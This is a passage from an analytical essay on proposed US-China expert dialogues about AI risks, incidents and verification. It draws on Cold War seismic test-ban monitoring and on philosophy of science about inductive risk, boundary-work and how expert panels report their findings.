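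TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would first have to decide which operations count as major and how much a human has to do. An officer who approves a computer's recommendation in two seconds is "involved" in some sense, and a satellite could not show how long the officer considered it.

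In VOA's report, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggested a more basic task. He said there were still no concrete scenarios showing how AI errors might start or escalate a war, and he wanted people to do "this homework before paying a terrible price". A joint group could work on such scenarios without agreeing on any limits.

The incident channel is also less definite than some of the announcements imply. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a way to notify each other, and that it remained unclear what this would cover and how it would work. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

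### The bodies that researchers have proposed

In October 2026, a month after the White House accord, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called in an open letter for an international body to oversee AI systems capable of cyberattacks. They thought voluntary promises by companies were not enough. CNA reports that they wanted developers to keep such models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight.

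Their proposal has critics. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and argues that recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. This is a stronger objection to the signatories' wider fears than to the body they proposed, because engineering failures are a reason to want containment standards. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had said a few days earlier that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems.

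The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposes talks on AI risks and incidents between the American and Chinese governments alone. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren model these talks on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officials from the two countries discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when officials meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and see some practical or strategic value in attending.

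In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting (2026), a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, comes closest to proposing technical work on verification. Dong wants scientists to develop repeatable tests, records that a developer cannot alter unnoticed, and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's design or data. The article describes a shared research programme but does not propose a formal body with a mandate from governments.

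| Proposal | Who would take part | Task | What governments would still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' letter | An international body | Set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, eventually public | Whether to create the body, and what powers to give it |
| Godek and Elmgren | Appointed leaders, with subgroups of technical officials, industry and cybersecurity representatives | Agree definitions, share information, set notification procedures and review incidents | How to respond to an incident |
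| Dong | Scientists from China, the United States, Europe, Singapore and elsewhere | Work out which abilities to test, what evidence to require and how to check it without exposing secrets | Where to draw red lines |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Technical experts from government agencies, with senior officials | Exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks | Their own rules on AI, and whether to negotiate any agreement |

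The seismic experts in Geneva designed and tested a network for detecting violations of a future treaty. None of these bodies would do quite the same. Dong's scientists would mostly examine models that a developer had submitted for testing. The incident dialogue could still help prepare for verification, because governments must agree on what an incident is before they can report one, just as inspectors need a definition of a violation.

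Other Chinese researchers have proposed similarly limited steps. Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, suggested exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, and exercises in which the two countries work through possible accidents, jointly or in parallel. She worries that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supports exchanges on testing and incident reports, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that America had defined alone. A joint group would have an advantage here, because Chinese officials might trust a test that their own scientists had helped to write.

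### Whether technical work should come first

Dong argues that diplomats are wrong to try to rebuild trust before cooperating. During the Cold War, seismic monitoring, satellite images and inspections meant neither side had to rely entirely on the other's goodwill. Dong therefore argues that scientists should build ways to check AI now, while trust is scarce.

The seismic group's history only partly supports this, since governments did not negotiate the treaty that used the group's design until after the Cold War. Dong also accepts that political arguments over red lines and the source of test data will continue.

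One objection is that experts would give away secrets. Asia Society reports that the US government is developing a test of models' cyber abilities, which is classified partly because publishing the thresholds could reveal what American agencies can do. Officials are therefore unlikely to show the thresholds to Chinese experts. Accusations of Chinese hacking make cyber abilities an even more sensitive subject. Asia Society thinks talks could start more easily with the misuse of AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because neither government wants others to acquire them.

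Experience in the United States suggests that agencies can sometimes share a method while protecting the secrets behind it. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration and American national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting. They and Anthropic developed filters to block dangerous requests, and other American developers are learning how the filters work. Such sharing is easier among companies in one country than between rival countries.

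The fear of leaks is also a weaker argument against designing monitoring equipment than against sharing tests of dangerous abilities, because researchers already publish designs for devices that check how AI chips are used, and both sides would have to examine such a device before trusting it. Leaks would become a concern again when experts wanted to try the device in a working data centre.

The second worry is delay. The dialogue took longer to start than Bessent had predicted, and Asia Society expected a lasting arrangement to take at least one to two years to build. Some American politicians want to move much faster. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced AI development that "can't wait until 2027", and anyone who agrees with her might see two years of expert meetings as an excuse for delay. There is no evidence that either government has deliberately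 stalled, and a lack of suitable agencies could explain much of the delay. The risk would be greater if governments made every other step wait for the experts to finish.

Some people worry that taking part would imply a commitment. Before the September summit, Harding (2026) argued in *Xi Comes to Washington*, a Heritage Foundation paper, that Trump should preserve America's strategic leverage and avoid trading away a lasting advantage. He was writing about relations with China in general, but a reader who shared his concern could see a study of AI limits as the first step towards accepting them. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, however, would like the talks to lead to agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI.

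Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators think Washington asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, the reverse of Bessent's explanation. Each side can thus suspect the other of using safety to slow it down. Governments could reduce the worry about commitments by borrowing a clause from the seismic group's 1976 mandate, under which sending an expert did not bind a state to accept the result, but this would not remove the suspicion about motives.

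### The Brookings case for a modest exchange

MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid these problems by not negotiating. They want specialists from government agencies in both countries to meet often and share what they know about a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable software in critical infrastructure. The specialists would also compare ways to test models before release and keep them under control. Each government would then act on its own, without making its safety measures conditional on the other's.

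MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. If American experts described a useful test, China could adopt it because it worked, without promising anything in return. MacCarthy and Schonander reject McGuire's approach because it would turn the dialogue into something like an arms control negotiation. They would also wait until the two sides had built up some trust before taking up limits on release or the red lines that the analyst Paul Triolo wants the two governments to define on matters such as cyber operations and the theft of models.

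To avoid a repeat of Geneva, they would send senior officials along with the experts. They would also exclude the subjects most likely to cause a quarrel. American officials should not press China to restrict its open models, which anyone can download and modify, and Chinese experts should not expect access to the most capable American models. Anthropic has already refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Claude Mythos.

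This is probably the easiest proposal for both governments to accept, and it resembles what Bessent described four months later. Each side's specialists could also learn how the other tests its models, which would be useful if politicians ever wanted an agreement. But an exchange of best practices depends on what each side chooses to share, whereas a verification group has to assume that someone is cheating and estimate the chance of catching them.

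MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep export controls out of the talks. That makes sense for a discussion of safety tests, but it would seriously hamper a group working on verification, because the most developed methods depend on knowing where AI chips are. On 16 November the United States announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and China threatened countermeasures. If Chinese experts handed over a list of their country's chips, American officials could use it to enforce those rules.

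## Can technical findings be kept apart from political choices?

The exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander propose would leave every political decision to governments, and the seismologists in Geneva worked under a similar rule for twenty years. The argument for dividing the work this way has four steps:

1. Evidence can settle whether a method would detect a stated violation, how often it would fail and what it would cost.
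2. Whether that performance is good enough depends on a country's interests and on how much risk it will accept.
3. Experts on earthquakes, microbes or computer chips have no special authority over a country's interests or its tolerance of risk.
4. A panel of such experts should therefore report on feasibility and stop there.

Few people claim that seismologists have special authority on national interests, but that alone is no reason for them to withhold an opinion. The usual argument against a panel judging whether verification is adequate is that its scientific expertise would give the judgment undue weight. A senator might take a view of Russian intentions more seriously because it came from someone who can read a seismogram. Governments are also more willing to send experts when the findings cannot commit them to anything.

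Critics have mostly questioned the other steps. Some doubt that feasibility can be determined from evidence alone, and others ask who decided where the technical part ends.

### How much evidence is enough

The American philosopher Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner compared testing a drug for poison with testing a batch of belt buckles for defects. We would want to be much surer about the drug. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

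A panel runs the same risk when it calls a monitoring method feasible. In this invented example, a network is either strong, catching 90 per cent of hidden explosions, or weak, catching 70 per cent. The panel stages 20 hidden explosions and will call the network feasible if it catches at least *m* of them. A network that catches each explosion with probability *p* passes with probability

Σ C(20, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*), summed from *k* = *m* to 20,

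where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* explosions out of 20.

| Pass mark (out of 20) | Chance that a weak network passes | Chance that a strong network fails |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24% | 4% |
| 17 | 11% | 13% |
| 18 | 4% | 32% |
| 19 | 1% | 61% |

Passing a weak network could lead a government into a treaty that its rival can break, while failing a strong one could deprive everybody of a treaty that would have worked. If the network detects 17 explosions in a trial, a panel that required 17 will call it feasible and a panel that required 18 will not. Seismology provides no basis for choosing between these thresholds, and statistical custom provides little. According to a textbook that Rudner quotes, the usual significance levels, such as 5 per cent, became established "without any rigid theoretical justification".

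A larger trial would reduce both false positives and false negatives. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, makes this point about animal tests of toxic chemicals, but adds that a two-year cancer study of only 200 rats cost about $3 million. A larger sample is even harder to get with nuclear tests, and the committees that studied how well a cavity muffles a nuclear explosion had data from only two.

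Governments could decide for themselves how confident a panel must be in its findings. *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA* (Jasanoff, 1992) describes a similar case in American pollution law. In 1976 a federal appeals court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could restrict industry without certain proof of harm, because agencies "are not limited to scientific fact, to 95% certainties". Judges interpreting an act of Congress thus settled how sure the agency's scientists needed to be. A verification panel's mandate could also set the required level of confidence, but neither the seismologists' mandate of 1976 nor the one for VEREX, the expert group on biological weapons, did so.

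### Reporting a probability instead

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. In his example, from *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey 1956), a batch of polio vaccine may contain live virus. A doctor wants to use it on a child, and a vet wants to use it on a monkey. If the scientist simply declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict will be too lax for one of them or too strict for the other. Jeffrey thought the scientist should instead tell both the probability that the batch is safe and let each decide whether to use it.

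In the example of the network, a result of exactly 17 is about 2.7 times as likely from a strong network as from a weak one. A panel that began by thinking the two equally likely would now be 73 per cent sure that the network is strong. On Jeffrey's rule, which is to choose the action with the greater expected value, a government should trust the network if

*P* > *F* / (*F* + *M*),

where *P* is the probability that the network is strong, *F* the cost of trusting a weak one and *M* the cost of turning down a strong one. A government that thinks the two mistakes equally bad needs more than 50 per cent, so it signs. One that thinks trusting a weak network four times as bad needs more than 80 per cent, so it refuses. The panel doesn't have to know what either of them fears.

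Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that saying the probability is 73 per cent means accepting a hypothesis about the probability, which raises the same problem again. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis or any other, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account looks nothing like ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws, without probabilities.

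Douglas's rejoinder matters more to a working panel. She argues that scientists weigh the consequences of errors when they choose a method, classify the data and pick a model to interpret them, long before they have a probability to report. One of her examples is a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical toxicologists gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Regulators relied heavily on the study. Pathologists have examined the same slides of female rats' livers at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. Treating every borderline case as harmless makes dioxin look safer and may leave the public with too little protection, while treating them all as cancer may impose needless costs on industry. The usual remedy, hiding which rats had received which dose, could not fully work because the higher doses left visible damage.

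The choice of model had larger effects. Some countries assumed that dioxin is harmless below a certain dose and set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than countries such as the United States, which assumed that the risk shrinks with the dose but never reaches zero.

Seismologists also have to judge borderline cases. Suppose one of the 17 detections was barely above the noise. If the analysts count it as a miss, leaving 16 detections, the panel's confidence that the network is strong drops from 73 to 41 per cent. An expert's estimate before the trial matters about as much. One who gave the network only a one-in-five chance of being strong would be 40 per cent confident afterwards, even with all 17 detections. A government that receives only the 73 per cent figure cannot see how it depends on these two choices.

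The philosopher Katie Steele concedes that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but contends in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that people who advise governments still have to make value judgements, partly because of the form in which they must report. For instance, experts who believe the probability of an outcome is between 60 and 75 per cent have to decide whether to use the climate panel's word "likely", which starts at 66 per cent, and they will probably think about what readers will do with it.

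Feasibility is still a question of evidence. Douglas argues that wanting something to be true is never evidence for it, and that there is no need to weigh the consequences of error when the chance of error is tiny. The objection therefore matters more for some findings than for others. It matters little for the 2012 finding that the test ban network could detect explosions well below the one kiloton governments had hoped for, because the margin was so wide that a few faint signals would not have changed the result. It matters much more for the 2002 estimate of the largest test a country could hide, which rests largely on judgement. Jeffrey's reply works reasonably well if a panel also publishes its doubtful cases and shows how much its answer changes when it treats them differently.

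### Who chooses the cheater and the treaty

Before experts can estimate anything, somebody has to decide what the treaty forbids, how hard to assume the other side will try to cheat, and which methods are worth studying. These are political choices, and they can determine the result. A panel might honestly report excellent odds of catching a violation if told to study only declared data centres, but poor odds if told to include hidden ones.

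Rudner mentions the argument that scientists make value judgements when they select problems, but he found it weak because opponents could reply that choosing a problem comes before the science begins. Expert panels do work in that order, since governments write the problem into the mandate, as they did with the six criteria they gave VEREX.

Governments often disagree about what a treaty should cover, so they leave its scope undefined and the experts have to assume one. A panel can avoid picking sides by reporting results for several possible treaties and several kinds of cheater. This would be especially useful for AI, because records of chip use that are far too imprecise to enforce a strict training limit may be good enough for a higher one. But three possible limits, three kinds of cheater and four sets of methods make 36 results, and most ministers will read a summary that mentions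 perhaps five. Whoever picks those five has some political influence, though their selection is easier to check than an unstated assumption.

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, wants assessments to examine such choices openly. The abstract of Jasanoff's *Technologies of Humility* lists four things modest assessments should examine: framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning. Distribution is easy to overlook in verification. A seismic panel may report the expected number of false alarms for the whole world, even though most of the resulting inspections would fall on countries with many earthquakes. Seismologists could easily work out the figure for each country, but someone has to ask for it.

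Jasanoff (2005), in *Judgment Under Siege*, also doubts that better questions will always produce clear answers. She argues that uncertainty and ignorance work against unambiguous technical solutions to many of the risks governments now face. Her argument applies better to detecting hidden AI chips than to seismology, where the experts could at least calculate how far a signal would carry.

### Who draws the line

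The sociologist Thomas Gieryn was more interested in how scientists use claims about where science ends than in where it ends. He coined the term "boundary-work" for how they publicly distinguish science from other activities to protect their authority, money or independence. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) begins with the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who presented science as factual and useful to distinguish it from religion. Since engineering was also useful, he presented science as pure and theoretical when contrasting the two.

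Gieryn's modern case is close to arms control. In 1982 the Reagan administration feared that Soviet weapons were benefiting from American research, and the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optics conference. A National Academy of Sciences panel argued that universities do basic research, which had contributed very little to the leakage, so the government should not restrict open university research. In the same report, the panel told legislators that this research was essential to American technology and hinted that it needed more money. Gieryn observes that the panel separated basic from applied science when it wanted to prevent controls, but played down the distinction when it wanted support. He does not accuse its members of bad faith, because science is both pure and applied.

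Jasanoff (1987), in *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science*, found that officials and interest groups, as well as scientists, try to draw the boundary between science and policy. She studied American regulators, whose opponents pick apart the science behind a proposed rule to expose its weak points. The regulators must then rebuild a plausible scientific case, or the rule loses its legitimacy. All sides have an interest in what counts as science, because that settles who may interpret it. In her own summary of this work, *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, Jasanoff concludes that advisers and officials create the boundary between science and policy in the course of giving advice, rather than starting with one that already exists.

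In verification talks, governments have drawn the line between technical and political questions so as to keep the decisions they cared about. Khrushchev at first refused technical talks on the ground that ending nuclear tests was a political problem and the talks were a way of delaying. A year later Soviet negotiators called the number of inspections a political question, while Western negotiators hoped that experts could agree on criteria for inspections. In 1976 the United States insisted that seismologists must not judge whether the network they designed was adequate, which left Washington free to reject it.

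The line between technical findings and political choices can still be useful. The 1976 mandate served American interests, but it also let seismologists from both sides of the Cold War work together for two decades on a design that ended up in a treaty. Later writers have stopped asking for complete separation. *Boundary Organizations*, by Lemos and Kirchhoff, describes a shift towards bodies that connect science with decision-making while preventing either from dominating the other. The seismic group fits this description rather well, since governments named its members and renewed its mandate but did not negotiate its travel-time calculations.

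Gieryn and Jasanoff do undermine the assumption that some questions are inherently political. A panel that leaves a subject out should be able to say who excluded it and why. The UN Scientific Advisory Board put political challenges beyond the scope of its brief on AI, and then argued that verification would reduce geopolitical tension. Jasanoff's history of the Environmental Protection Agency suggests the harm such a mismatch can do. Under constant attack, the agency came to defend its science less by the truth of its findings than by the procedures behind them. The public still demanded knowledge free of politics, and Jasanoff calls the resulting gap between practice and expectation "almost intolerable".

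### Experts who shape what governments want

Those who argue for separation assume that a government already knows its country's interests and needs only facts from experts. Peter Haas, an American political scientist, questioned this in a 1992 article on what he called epistemic communities, networks of specialists who share an understanding of how a problem works, tests of valid knowledge, certain values and a policy aim. Haas argued that when officials face a problem they do not understand, they turn to these specialists to find out what is at stake for their country and how to protect it, and that the specialists then influence what the government wants. In the same journal issue, Emanuel Adler applied the idea to the American strategists and scientists who developed the theory of arms control, which he thought helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

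If Haas is right, a panel that never mentions adequacy may still change what a government considers adequate. A minister who has heard for years that one-kiloton explosions are detectable may come to regard one kiloton as the natural standard. The history of the test ban supports this only modestly, since governments opened negotiations after the Cold War ended, long after the seismic group had described its network. Haas's account also poses a problem for panels, because it attributes experts' influence partly to a shared policy aim, which a body that promises governments only facts is not supposed to have. The small circle of researchers behind the 2025 reports on AI verification may fit his account better.

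Roger Pielke, another American political scientist, offered a more practical scheme in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He distinguished a science arbiter, who answers decision-makers' factual questions, from an honest broker, who sets out the range of policies open to them and what each would involve, and an issue advocate, who argues for one policy. Pielke accepted open advocacy but objected to experts who argue for a policy while claiming only to report the science. He thought that an arbiter works best when people broadly agree on aims and the science is fairly certain, and that an honest broker is more useful when people disagree or the science is uncertain.

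The seismologists of 1976 had a mandate to act as arbiters. Verification seldom meets Pielke's conditions for that role, because rival governments almost by definition disagree about aims. An honest broker could have shown governments what they would gain and lose with 50, 100 or 170 stations and at different false-alarm rates, then left the choice to them. This would have gone beyond judging whether a method works, without telling any government to sign. VEREX did not go that far because designing a complete regime was outside its mandate, so governments never saw the alternatives side by side. A broker also has to decide which options to include. Pielke thought a committee with varied members could do this better than one person, and a panel drawn from rival states at least meets that condition.

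### Agreement, dissent and ranges

Panels usually try to produce a report that all their members support. Governments find an agreed report hard to disown, especially if they have approved it line by line, and a minister with no scientific training cannot easily judge between two groups of experts. Agreement is also evidence for a finding when the members had reasons to disagree. When American and Soviet seismologists endorsed the same detection threshold, their agreement was stronger evidence than either group's endorsement would have been alone.

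But a panel can report a consensus even when its members disagree. When seven pathologists re-examined the dioxin slides in 1990, at the paper industry's request, they could not agree on how to classify some of the growths, so they voted. Their published account defined consensus as agreement by at least four of the seven, which Douglas points out is a simple majority. A reader who saw only the final tumour counts would not have known that three experts might have counted differently.

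Consensus can also hide outcomes that are unlikely but serious. Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that a rival could secretly test a five-kiloton weapon. Eight say 2 per cent and two say 40 per cent. All ten could sign a sentence calling such a test "unlikely". The average of their estimates, about 10 per cent, would also be misleading, because nobody on the panel holds that view. A government that greatly fears such a test needs to know that two members put the chance at 40 per cent and, above all, why. They may know of a suitable salt formation that the others have overlooked, or they may simply distrust the rival.

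Published dissent can be exploited politically. In 1959 the experts in Geneva attached a separate annex for each delegation, so each government could quote its own scientists. An opponent of a treaty needs only one dissenter to claim that the science is unsettled. A range of estimates is harder to exploit, but a range given without reasons, such as the UN brief's spread of estimates for AI hardware, does not help much.

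The seismic group let members add separate views to an agreed text, but they still avoided open dissent, so permission to disagree was evidently not enough. A panel could instead have each member write down an estimate and the reasons for it before the discussion starts, and publish these with the agreed text. Experts under government instructions would probably still give the numbers their governments preferred. But if the estimates split by nationality on only one question, governments would know which finding to check first.
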